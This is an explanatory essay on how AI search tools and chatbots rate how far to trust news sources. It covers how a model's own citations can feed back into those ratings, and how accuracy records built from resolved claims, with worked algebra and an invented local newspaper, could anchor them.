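# Anchoring source-trust ratings to accuracy records that a model's own citations cannot move

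## What source-trust ratings are and how a model can move them

A source-trust rating, or trust rating, is a number that a system uses to decide how much weight to give a source's statements. The source can be a newspaper, a government office, a blogger or a whole website. Search engines have long needed these ratings because a query matches far more pages than anyone will read. Chatbots and AI search tools depend on them even more, since they read a handful of pages for the user and return one answer with a few links. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that a system that cites without mistakes still has to find sources that deserve trust.

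The people who make the ratings also use the AI systems. If a chatbot cites a newspaper more often, more people come across the paper, some of them come to trust it more, and their trust can then influence which sources the chatbot chooses. One proposed remedy ties the rating to a record of how often the source turned out to be right, because citing a newspaper more often cannot make its past stories more accurate. How well this works depends on who keeps the record and how.

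### Who makes the ratings

Ordinary readers make many source-trust ratings, for example by answering surveys about how far they trust an outlet or by voting on a website. These ratings are called lay trust, to distinguish them from findings about accuracy. Google's Preferred Sources feature is a simple example. Readers mark the sites they like, and Google shows them those sites more often in Top Stories. Since the changes described in Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, it also labels those sites in AI Overviews and AI Mode, where the search engine answers in AI-written prose. By August 2026, people had picked more than 600,000 sites, according to Loew (2026) in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*.

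There is a decent case for using lay trust ratings, which are cheap to collect and plentiful. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which crowds' assessments of news outlets came close to those of experts.

Professional raters work more slowly and use a checklist. NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100, and its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine pass-fail tests, each worth a fixed number of points. The most points, 22, go to sites that avoid publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level. Effective practices for correcting errors earn 12.5. Accuracy is only part of the score, because other tests have little to do with whether the stories are true. A site that hides its owners and blurs the line between advertising and news would lose 15 points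 even if all its stories were correct.

Algorithms rate sources too, and the older ones mostly measure popularity. PageRank, on which Google built its search engine, scores a page by the links that point to it. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a Google paper, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) call such signals "exogenous" because they come from outside the page, and note that gossip sites with high PageRank scores are not generally considered reliable. They propose rating a source by the accuracy of its facts instead, defining accuracy as the probability that a value the source gives for a fact is correct. This definition does not penalize a small site for having few facts. Google still uses a popularity signal when it puts a "Highly Cited" badge on articles that many other stories cite.

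*TRACE* (2025) describes a small language model trained to read an article and give it a reliability score between 0.1 and 1.0, without using links or fact tables. Its developers tested it on sources that were not in the training set, so that the model would have to base its scores on the text rather than on which outlets had scored well in training.

### Where a model uses a rating

Systems use source-trust ratings most directly at retrieval, when they look up documents before writing an answer from them. Normally they rank the documents by how closely they match the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that similarity score by a reliability number for the type of source, so a page from a well-rated type of source can outrank one that matches the question slightly better. A cruder method is to exclude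 sources rated below a cutoff. NewsGuard says its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, excludes any site that scores below 60 out of 100.

A rating can also be shown to the user without affecting the model's choice of sources. NewsGuard (2026) offers a browser extension that displays its scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. For example, it shows a score of 15 for the Russian state news agency TASS.

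Trust is less visible when a model learns it in training. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, notes that developers usually train models on text without source labels, so the model must tell sources apart mainly by their style. It suggests attaching the web domain to each document during training. A model can then pick up which domains' statements tend to agree with the rest of what it learns. An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) gives an idea of how. Researchers fine-tuned models on two fictional news outlets that described the same chatbots differently, along with demonstrations that matched one outlet more often than the other, and the models came to follow the outlet that the demonstrations favoured. The models learned something like a trust rating from the data without being given one as a number.

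Human ratings can also be used as a reward in training. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this for Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. One model would learn to predict how different kinds of users rate a note, and its predictions would serve as the reward for training another model to write notes. The proposal is about notes, but a developer could use readers' ratings of sources in the same way.

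### One round of the loop

The Tarnbrook Gazette is an invented local newspaper, and all the figures for it are invented too. Out of every 100 checkable statements it prints, 95 are correct. Its trust rating in a popular AI assistant is 50 out of 100. The assistant's developer bases that rating on what users say about the sources they know.

In spring the developer reorganises its search index for reasons unrelated to Tarnbrook, and the Gazette's pages begin to come up more often. The assistant used to cite the paper in one in twenty answers about the town and now cites it in one in five. This increases the Gazette's exposure, which is how often people meet a source or claim because a model cites, summarises or ranks it. People who have never bought a copy now see its name under answers about bin collections and court cases.

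Later the developer asks users to rate sources again. Some take the assistant's citations of the Gazette as evidence that it is sound. Others just recognise a name they would have skipped a year before. The average rating is now 56. The developer puts the new figure into its ranking, and the assistant starts citing the Gazette ahead of the county paper in answers where the Gazette used to come second. More people see the Gazette as a result, and the cycle starts again from 56.

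The Gazette's reporters work as they did before, and 95 in 100 of its statements are still correct. How much further its rating climbs depends on the loop gain, which is the share of a small change in a rating that returns as a further change after one round of citing and rating. The county paper's rating may be falling through the same process.

A real local paper would probably start with less exposure. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* reports on a test in which Searchable, a firm that specialises in AI search visibility, asked five AI assistants questions about 100 British towns and cities. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most. Searchable has a commercial interest in the subject, but if its figures are roughly right, a small change in retrieval could multiply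 a local paper's exposure.

Some designs contain most of the loop within a single system. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that keeps a running reliability score for each source, updates it from users' feedback and uses it to reorder the documents for later answers. The system also scores how much the model uses each source's documents, and uses that second score when choosing which sources to search.

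Recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, had the same problem earlier. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) treat the ratings a company observes as a mixture of users' true preferences and the recommender's influence on them. They show how to separate the two, but only with strong assumptions about how the recommender behaves. Without such assumptions, they say, any given rating is as likely to come from the system as from the user. Similarly, a developer who looks at the Gazette's 56 can't tell from the number alone how much of it is due to the assistant.

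A model can also favour certain sources for reasons unrelated to this loop. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tests which scientific papers language models cite when the papers they see are chosen at random, and the citations are still concentrated on certain papers. This preference comes from the model itself, so steadier outside ratings would not necessarily remove it.

### What an anchor has to do

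An anchor is an input to the trust rating that is meant not to be affected by the feedback loop between the model's citations and the rating. If a source's exposure changes but its accuracy does not, the anchor should not change.

If the assistant cites one of two identical copies of the Gazette twenty times as often as the other, the anchor should still be the same for both. The anchors may differ slightly by chance if checkers look at different stories. Checkers may also measure the more-cited copy's accuracy more precisely because they examine more of its stories. Neither effect should systematically raise or lower the anchor.

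An anchor can meet the requirement and still be useless. Giving every source 50 points would meet it, and so would using a newspaper's age in years. A useful anchor must also change when accuracy changes. The word "only" in the requirement matters here because exposure sometimes does change accuracy. NewsGuard says that its chatbot will split revenue with the publishers it cites. Suppose the Gazette spends such revenue on a second court reporter, and its errors fall from 5 in 100 to 3. The citations led to a real improvement, so a good rating should rise. The rating should fall if the editors instead notice that the assistant favours whichever page appears first, start publishing before anyone has phoned the council, and let errors rise to 9 in 100.

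An anchor can respond to exposure, but it should do so only through changes in what the source gets right and wrong. A newspaper's rating can rise after its citations do whether or not its reporting has become more accurate, so telling the two cases apart requires checking its stories.

### What goes into an accuracy record

An accuracy record, which lists a source's checked claims and the verdict on each, could anchor the source's trust rating. The record has three main inputs.

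Resolved claims are the most straightforward case. To resolve a claim is to settle whether it was true, using a stated rule and stated evidence. For example, the Gazette reports in March that the town swimming pool will reopen by 1 June. The rule might be that the pool counts as open if it admits paying swimmers on or before that date, and the evidence might be the council's admissions log. On 2 June someone checks the log and records the result. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people work out what to trust, describes software that would do this on a large scale. It would collect a person's or organisation's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind separately. Forethought prefers this to a general "reputation", which lumps many qualities together and is easier to game.

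Sources publish their own corrections. For example, the Gazette might report that the planning committee approved a car park by seven votes to four, then print a notice the next day that the vote was six to five. The notice shows that the newsroom made an error and that it admits its errors. NewsGuard gives weight to admitting errors and generally looks for at least one published correction a year.

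Fact-check verdicts come from outsiders who choose a statement, investigate it and publish a finding. For example, if the Gazette reports that new speed cameras raised £2 million in their first month, a fact-checking group might obtain the police figures and rate the claim false. Many such verdicts already exist. NewsGuard says its catalogue of false claims in the news holds 64,000 examples, and its chatbot draws on them when it answers.

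### Five routes from exposure to a rating

A rating built purely on such a record would take no account of what readers think of the Gazette. Readers' opinions are only one of the ways in which exposure can reach a rating, however. There are five:

1. Readers' opinions: people who meet a source more often may rate it differently, whatever its accuracy.
2. The choice of what to check: checkers may go first to the claims that many people have seen, so that the checking probability, the chance that they pick a given claim for verification, rises with exposure.
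3. The verdict: whoever settles a claim, a person or an AI system, may rely on the sources that models have already made prominent.
4. The outcome itself: some claims are self-altering, which means that their spread changes whether they turn out true.
5. The source's behaviour: a source that wants a better rating may change what it publishes, what it corrects and what it leaves out.

Similar routes exist wherever predictions affect the data they are based on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of these effects in machine learning, describes feedback loops that work through sampling, outcomes and people who adapt to the model.

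Two of the routes are already partly visible in how NewsGuard operates. Its *Updates to Ratings* lists a high-profile piece of content and a high-profile error among the events that can prompt another look at a site, and a model's citations can help make a story high-profile. On behaviour, the company's founders say that more than 500 news sites have improved their practices in line with its criteria, though Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, describes the changes as tweaks to the sites' online presence.

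That difference of opinion matters for an anchor because a source can change its behaviour without changing its accuracy. If the Gazette hires someone to check its stories before publication, it becomes more accurate, and the anchor should reflect that. If it only stops giving dates for the reopening of the swimming pool, checkers have one fewer claim to test, but its reporters know no more than they did before.

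## How much an accuracy record weakens the feedback loop

The Gazette's rise from 50 to 56 is fictional, but researchers have tested several of the steps behind it on real people and models. None of the experiments below follows a rating through a full round of citing and rating, so none measures the loop gain. They do suggest where exposure has a strong effect and where it has little. If the loop gain is known, the effect of adding an accuracy record can be calculated with simple algebra.

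### Popularity and choice

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They ran two experiments with 14,341 participants in all, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with all counts at zero.

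In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose without seeing any counts. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by the choices of the people who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

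Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top, than in the first, which showed them in a grid in random order. An AI system that puts its highest-rated sources first is more like the second experiment. But the experiments measured music downloads, which depend on taste, and people can download a song without judging whether the band is honest.

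In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the songs' apparent popularity in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. The false counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) makes a good argument that such errors usually fade. A worse option keeps its lead only if the share of people choosing it next is at least as large as the share who chose it before. Suppose 15% of people would choose it if left alone, but 95% of the early choosers picked it by accident. If later people choose it at a rate halfway between those two figures, 55% of them choose it. The overall share then drops to 75%, the next group feels less pressure to choose it, and the better option eventually takes the lead. van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies,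 including the music markets, and found the better options gaining popularity in each. He also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option won every trial.

His argument assumes that people can still see the unpopular options, which may not be true of AI citation, and he explicitly sets aside cases where media attention restricts access to them. Someone browsing 48 songs can try the one at the bottom, but an assistant's answer about Tarnbrook's bin collections shows readers only the few sources it cites, so they may never learn that the county paper covered the story better.

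### Lay trust and familiarity

Lay ratings of news sources can closely match those of professional fact-checkers. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, surveyed two groups of about 1,000 Americans on how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. The list contained 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 sites that published fake news, according to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same sources. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. All but one of the mainstream outlets scored higher than every hyperpartisan and fake news site.

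Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the mainstream outlets but had similarly low opinions of the fake ones. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* reports that in one of the surveys, Democrats rated fake news sites 1.9 out of 5 on average and Republicans rated them 1.7. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* reports that politically balanced lay ratings also agree very closely with NewsGuard's.

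Experts are an imperfect standard too. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three professional fact-checkers' ratings of individual articles had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and all three put an article in the same category only 49% of the time. Judging an article is a different task from judging an outlet, so 0.62 and 0.90 are not directly comparable, but a developer who discarded lay ratings would lose useful information.

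However, the 0.90 correlation mostly reflects agreement about bad sites. Rand told MIT Sloan, his business school, that it was so high because neither the public nor the fact-checkers trusted the fake and hyperpartisan sites. A crowd could agree closely with fact-checkers on this list even if it couldn't tell one mainstream outlet from another. A developer choosing between the Gazette and the county paper needs that finer distinction.

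The crowd's ratings were also more accurate because people distrusted sources they did not know. When Pennycook and Rand left out the ratings of people who were unfamiliar with a source, the crowd became much worse at separating good sources from bad. Most people who know a fringe site have sought it out and like it, so without the others' ratings such sites scored almost as well as mainstream ones. Facebook had planned to leave out those ratings. Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018) quotes Facebook's head of News Feed, who thought it pointless to ask people whether they trusted a publisher they did not recognise.

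Unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign as long as people mostly hear of outlets for reasons connected with their quality. An AI assistant can break that connection. If it starts citing an obscure site in one answer in five, many people will recognise the site's name without having read it. If it stops citing a careful local paper, newcomers to the town may not recognise the paper's name and may distrust it. Excluding ratings from people who don't know an outlet does not solve this, because it removes the warning sign altogether. The surveys show that lay ratings agreed with professional ones when people learned of outlets in other ways. That agreement could weaken once a model's citations determine which outlets people know.

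Pennycook and Rand measured familiarity without changing it, so their surveys cannot show that making an outlet familiar would raise its rating. In experiments on individual claims, however, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that people judge a false story to be more accurate if they have seen it before. Repetition had no effect on completely implausible statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, but it did affect stories that were only slightly plausible. It is uncertain how much of this effect carries over from claims to the outlets that publish them.

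### AI labels, citations and repetition

Readers respond to an AI system's explicit verdicts. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw no labels, a second saw political-bias labels from Ground News, a third saw those labels reversed, and a fourth saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether each headline was accurate. People gave the highest ratings to headlines that ChatGPT had labelled accurate and the lowest to those it had labelled inaccurate. Despite the paper's title, Ground News labels raised the average accuracy rating slightly more than ChatGPT's did, but ChatGPT's effect varied less with people's politics.

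The headlines also carried random numbers of likes, shares and comments, which had no detectable effect on accuracy ratings (p = 0.19). This is evidence against the idea that people believe whatever looks popular, though Hoq and colleagues caution that the numbers may have meant little outside a real social network. The experiment did not test citations in AI answers, which fall between a like and a verdict. The loop gain could be high if readers take a citation as the assistant's endorsement, or close to zero if they treat it like a count of likes.

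Readers who do take citations as endorsements may be giving them too much weight. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting, over two weeks in February 2026. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but got 93.7% right. Across the six chatbots, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, with a p-value of 0.54. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a real relationship. The correlation also measures only how often a chatbot cites any source, so it does not show whether the outlets chatbots cite most are more accurate than others.

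The same audit has more direct evidence on exposure. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, although the BBC's reporting was the same for all three. Suzgun and colleagues think the gap probably reflects which companies comply with the BBC's restrictions on collecting its pages, as well as differences in search. An outlet's exposure can therefore depend heavily on a legal or technical decision unrelated to its accuracy, as the Gazette's did when the developer reorganised its index.

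Exposure can also affect a model's answers without first changing readers' opinions. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight language models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or thing. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. The models tended to follow governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

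Repetition could overturn these preferences. When the researchers showed the same table from a social media user twice and a government's conflicting table once, the preference moved by about 30 percentage points on average, enough that the models favoured the social media user. When two different users backed a claim in a single table, the preference moved by only about 6 points, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text. Telling them to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the repetition effect by up to 79%.

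Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts and made the models choose between fixed answers, so the effect may be smaller in a commercial search tool. But if it exists there, a model could prefer a source's story over conflicting ones because many sites have copied it, even if the source's trust rating never changed. An accuracy record that affects only the rating would not prevent this.

### How an anchor reduces the gain

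The loop gain, g, is how much a one-point rise in a source's rating raises its next rating through the extra citations it brings. In the Tarnbrook example, 15 extra citations per 100 answers raised readers' average rating by 6 points, or 0.4 points per extra citation. Suppose, to illustrate a strong loop, that each extra point of rating brings the paper another 2.25 citations per 100 answers. Those citations raise the next rating by 2.25 × 0.4 = 0.9 points, so g is 0.9.

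Now suppose that something pushes the rating up by one point and the push stays in place. The next round adds 0.9 points, the round after adds 0.81, and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g),

as long as g is between 0 and 1. At g = 0.9, the one-point push eventually raises the rating by 10 points. Most of this comes late. After one round of feedback the rise is only 1.9 points, so a developer who checked then would badly underestimate the loop. If the developer removed the push, the extra points would drain away at the same slow pace, losing a tenth of what was left each round. At g = 1 or more, the rises would not shrink, and the rating would climb until something stopped it.

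The formula works only for small pushes. For the Gazette's first 6-point rise, it gives a total rise of 60 points and a final rating of 110, which is above the maximum of 100. Well before the rating got that high, the assistant would be citing the paper in every answer about the town, so a higher rating could not bring it more citations.

Suppose the developer now bases part of the rating on an accuracy record. The record gets weight w, a number from 0 to 1, and lay trust gets the remaining 1 − w. When the rating rises by one point and exposure rises with it, lay trust rises by g points in the next round. The record changes by h points, where h measures how strongly the record responds to exposure. Each part counts according to its weight, so the new loop gain is

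(1 − w)g + wh.

With w = 0.5 and a record that does not respond to exposure (h = 0), the gain falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A one-point push to the rating grows to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 points, instead of 10. The rating also settles sooner, reaching about nine-tenths of its total rise after two rounds of feedback.

The accuracy record also reduces the initial effect of a change in readers' opinions, before the loop amplifies it. If a newspaper's advertising campaign raises lay trust by one point, the combined rating rises by half a point, which the loop increases to about 0.9. Without the record, the same campaign would have added 10 points.

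### When the record responds to exposure

A real record may not have h = 0, because exposure can change which claims checkers look at, what verdicts they reach and even whether some claims come true. Suppose h is 0.6. With w still at 0.5, the gain is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75, and a one-point push grows to 4 points. That is much better than 10, but the record now contributes to the rise. When the rating rises by 4 points, the Gazette's accuracy record rises by 2.4, even if its reporters make as many mistakes as before.

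Part of a positive h can be deserved, for example if the Gazette spends its citation revenue on a second court reporter, but the formula does not separate the deserved part from the rest.

The table shows the final effect of a one-point push to the rating when g is 0.9. The values of h are illustrations.

| Weight on the record (w) | h = 0 | h = 0.6 | h = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
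| 0.25 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

When h is 0, most of the reduction comes from raising w from 0 to 0.25, which cuts the effect from 10 points to about 3. When h is 0.6, even a rating based entirely on the record turns one point into 2.5. A weight of 0.45 would keep the effect below 2 in the first case, but no weight would in the second. Improving the record can reduce the effect more than increasing its weight. At w = 0.5, cutting h from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the effect from 4 to 2.5, the same as doubling the weight to 1. Adding the record would not weaken the loop if h were equal to g, and would strengthen it if h were larger.

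A negative h means that a source's record gets worse as the source becomes more visible. This could happen if checkers examine prominent sources more closely and record the extra errors they find without adjusting for the extra scrutiny. With h = −0.4 and w = 0.5, a one-point push grows to only 1.3 points. But the Gazette's record has fallen by about half a point even though 95 in 100 of its statements are still correct, while an obscure paper with the same error rate keeps a cleaner record. This error in the record weakens the loop, so a stable rating is not enough to show that the anchor measures accuracy.

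A strongly negative h can also make ratings swing. A higher rating brings more scrutiny, which lowers the record and then the rating. The lower rating reduces exposure and scrutiny, so the record recovers. The swings die out if the combined gain is between −1 and 0, but grow if it is below −1.

### Choosing the weight

Most accuracy records are incomplete, out of date and affected by exposure, so a large w carries these faults into the rating. A developer might give nearly all the weight to a record that had none of them.

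Many sources would have few checked claims. Suppose checkers have settled 20 of the Gazette's statements, chosen at random. Even if its true accuracy is 95%, the typical chance error in the record is about 5 percentage points, and one extra mistake lowers the record by 5 points. With 500 settled statements, the typical error is about 1 point. A large w on a short record would therefore make the rating drift less with exposure but vary more by chance.

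A developer could make the weight on the accuracy record grow with the number of checked claims, n, by setting w = n/(n + 50), where 50 is an arbitrary constant that controls how fast the weight grows. This rule would protect sources with many checked claims much better than new ones. With h = 0 and g = 0.9, a source with 500 checked claims gets a weight of 0.91, and a one-point push grows to only 1.1 points. A source with 20 checked claims gets a weight of 0.29, and the push grows to 2.8 points. A new outlet with no checked claims gets a weight of 0, and the push grows to the full 10 points.

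The developer could instead keep w fixed and fill the gap in a short record with a standard value, such as the average accuracy of similar outlets. This keeps the loop weak for every outlet, because the standard value does not depend on one outlet's exposure. However, a careful new outlet and a careless one start with the same record, and it takes many checked claims to tell them apart.

New and specialised outlets have trouble with lay trust too, because people distrust names they do not know. Rand suggested to MIT Sloan that people unfamiliar with an outlet should see a sample of its content before rating it. He also stressed that the raters should be a random sample, because a system in which anyone can rate anything is easy to game. Google's Preferred Sources instead lets readers pick the sites they like. If reading samples of an outlet's content made name recognition matter less, it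 would lower g itself. Cutting g from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the effect of a one-point push from 10 points to 2.5 even without an accuracy record, so a smaller w might be enough.

A long record is also slow to reflect real change. Suppose the Gazette starts rushing out stories and its accuracy falls from 95% to 91%. Checkers settle 10 of its claims a month, and the record covers the most recent 500. After six months, 60 of those claims date from after the change, so the record has fallen by only half a point. At w = 0.5 that lowers the rating by a quarter of a point, while lay trust may be rising because the assistant cites the paper more. A record of the last 100 claims would fall by 2.4 points in the same period. But the typical chance error in a record that short is about 2.2 points, so the developer could not be confident that the Gazette had become less accurate.

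## Scoring a source on claims that have been resolved

Someone would have to find a real newspaper's statements, decide what each one meant and determine whether it was true before they could say that 95 in 100 were correct. Forethought has proposed software, called "reliability tracking", that would do this automatically and warn readers in their browsers about unreliable sources. It would use a dated sample of each source's claims, and users could look up the individual verdicts and adjust the method. Forethought thinks the software is more or less feasible already, and several projects have built parts of it.

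### Collecting and sorting the claims

Collecting old statements can take longer than judging them. In 2022 Arb, a research firm, scored the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. According to *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Spicer points out in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that collection took five of the project's roughly eight person-weeks. Collecting statements from a newspaper with a complete digital archive would be much easier. An incomplete archive can bias the record, because the surviving texts may be the ones people kept quoting, and people may quote a prediction more if it came true.

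Each entry in Arb's spreadsheet has the exact wording of a prediction, the file it came from, the year the author made it, the year it was about, a verdict, and notes on how Arb reached it. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was and paid readers $5 for every cell they helped correct.

Spicer tested whether a language model could find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, in which Arb's team had found 14. In a typical run, OpenAI's o1 model found 10 of these and gave 7 of the 10 the same score as Arb on a three-point scale (right, ambiguous or wrong). The total number of predictions it found varied from 12 to 17 between runs, and from 6 to 17 with the older GPT-4o. Newer models would probably do better, but one article is a small test. If the list of claims changes with every run, the developer should extract the claims once, before anyone knows the outcomes,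 and keep that list.

The Gazette prints far more claims than anyone could check, so the developer would check a sample, preferably a random one. Forethought suggests using between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims for a meaningful record. Judging one claim might take an AI model thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Forethought estimates that a record would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how thorough the analysis is. The higher figure may be too much for one reader, but many readers can share the same record.

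The software then sorts the claims by type, because each type needs a different test. "The council approved the car park" is a factual claim, which can be checked against the minutes. "The pool will reopen by 1 June" is a forecast, which can be checked against what happened. "We will publish every councillor's expenses on Friday" is a promise, which the Gazette either keeps on time or doesn't. A newspaper can be careful with facts but poor at forecasting, and a single score would hide the difference.

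Many claims are too vague to test directly. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* argues that people currently have an incentive to be vague, because precise predictions are riskier. Forethought's best guess is to score each plausible reading and take a weighted average. Suppose the Gazette says the pool will reopen "by summer". The developer might give a weight of 0.3 to "by 1 June", 0.5 to "by 21 June" and 0.2 to "by 31 August". If the pool reopens on 10 June, the first reading is wrong and the other two are right, so the claim scores 0.7. The developer has to choose the weights before the pool reopens, or the Gazette's reputation could influence which reading seems natural.

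### Fixing the rule before the outcome

The same concern applies to the rule for resolving a claim. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) pairs every yes-or-no statement with a rule that names the deciding source. For example, one question dated 1 July 2026 is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it. Statisticians often revise growth figures, but revisions cannot change this verdict because the rule specifies first estimates.

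A time stamp shows that the source made its claim before the outcome was known. Without one, the Gazette could add a correct forecast to its March article in July. The date also shows what other people knew at the time, which helps in judging how hard the forecast was.

The developer should also save copies of the evidence and of the article, since newspapers edit stories online. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. One of its questions asked whether the US transport department would list certain road safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within that period and accepted it. Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't check or found copies from the right dates in the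 Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If nobody saves the evidence, a later checker has to search for it, and by then the search results may favour whichever account AI systems have cited most.

Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, used a model to grade commenters without a fixed rule. He gave ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and had it work out what had happened since and assign the grades. This took about an hour and cost $58. He reports no test of the grades' accuracy, and the model could use hindsight to interpret what a comment had predicted. The input also included the commenters' user names, so their later reputations could have affected their grades.

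A rule set in March would prevent much of this for the Gazette's swimming pool story. The claim would count as true if the council's log showed paying swimmers on 1 June, however popular the Gazette had become by then. The rule would not help if the story made the council hurry, and such a rule is hard to write when people disagree about which evidence to trust.

For disputed topics, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or marking the claim as controversial. Under the first option, a reader who trusts the county paper because an assistant keeps citing it would get a record based partly on those citations. Marking such claims as controversial and leaving them out of the score avoids this, but the record then covers less of what people argue about.

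### How accurately AI can settle claims

Bosse and colleagues ran one of the better tests of automatic resolution. Their software wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 about events due by the end of the year, and AI agents with web access resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent judged each question, one with a different prompt. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 then decided.

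A professional forecaster then settled 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and the other two questions should have had no answer because the evidence their rules required was unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. At that speed, 500 of the Gazette's claims would take about 108 hours.

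Real news claims would probably be harder to resolve because journalists don't write them to meet the criteria used to select these questions. The software had started with 14,073 questions and kept only those that other AI agents rated as unambiguous, worthwhile and easy to resolve.

Errors that are equally likely for every source do limited damage. If a judge reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, a paper with 95% true accuracy scores 90.5% and a paper with 90% scores 86%. Both scores are too low, but the more accurate paper still ranks higher.

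The errors may not be spread evenly across sources, however. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents sometimes took a lack of search results as evidence that an event hadn't happened. That inference is reasonable for a war, which everyone would report, but not for additions to a sanctions list. An agent could make the same mistake with a true story that only the Gazette had covered. If it wrongly rejected 8% of true claims from little-known papers and 2% from prominent ones, then, ignoring other errors, a little-known paper and a prominent one that were both 95% accurate would score 87% and 93%. Prominence would then affect the accuracy record even though the agent never looked at popularity.

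### Scoring facts and probabilities

The simplest score for factual claims is the share that are correct. If checkers find that 475 of the Gazette's 500 claims were true, its score is 0.95.

A forecast that gives a probability needs a different formula, usually the Brier score. If f is the probability that the source gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

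(f − o)².

Lower scores are better. A Gazette forecast that the pool has an 80% chance of reopening on time scores 0.04 if the pool does and 0.64 if it doesn't. The source's overall score is the average over all its forecasts. Always answering 50% gives an average of 0.25, so a source with a higher average has done worse than that.

The two measures are compatible because a flat statement is in effect a forecast of 100%. Its Brier score is 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false, so the average Brier score of flat statements is the share that were wrong.

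The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose an editor believes that the chance of an event is p but prints f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The editor cannot change the second part, and the first part is smallest when f equals p. A formula with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. If the editor believes the probability is 70%, printing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and printing 100% gives 0.30. Using the plain distance between f and o, a more obvious formula, would reward exaggeration, because printing 70% gives an expected distance of 0.42 and printing 100% gives 0.30.

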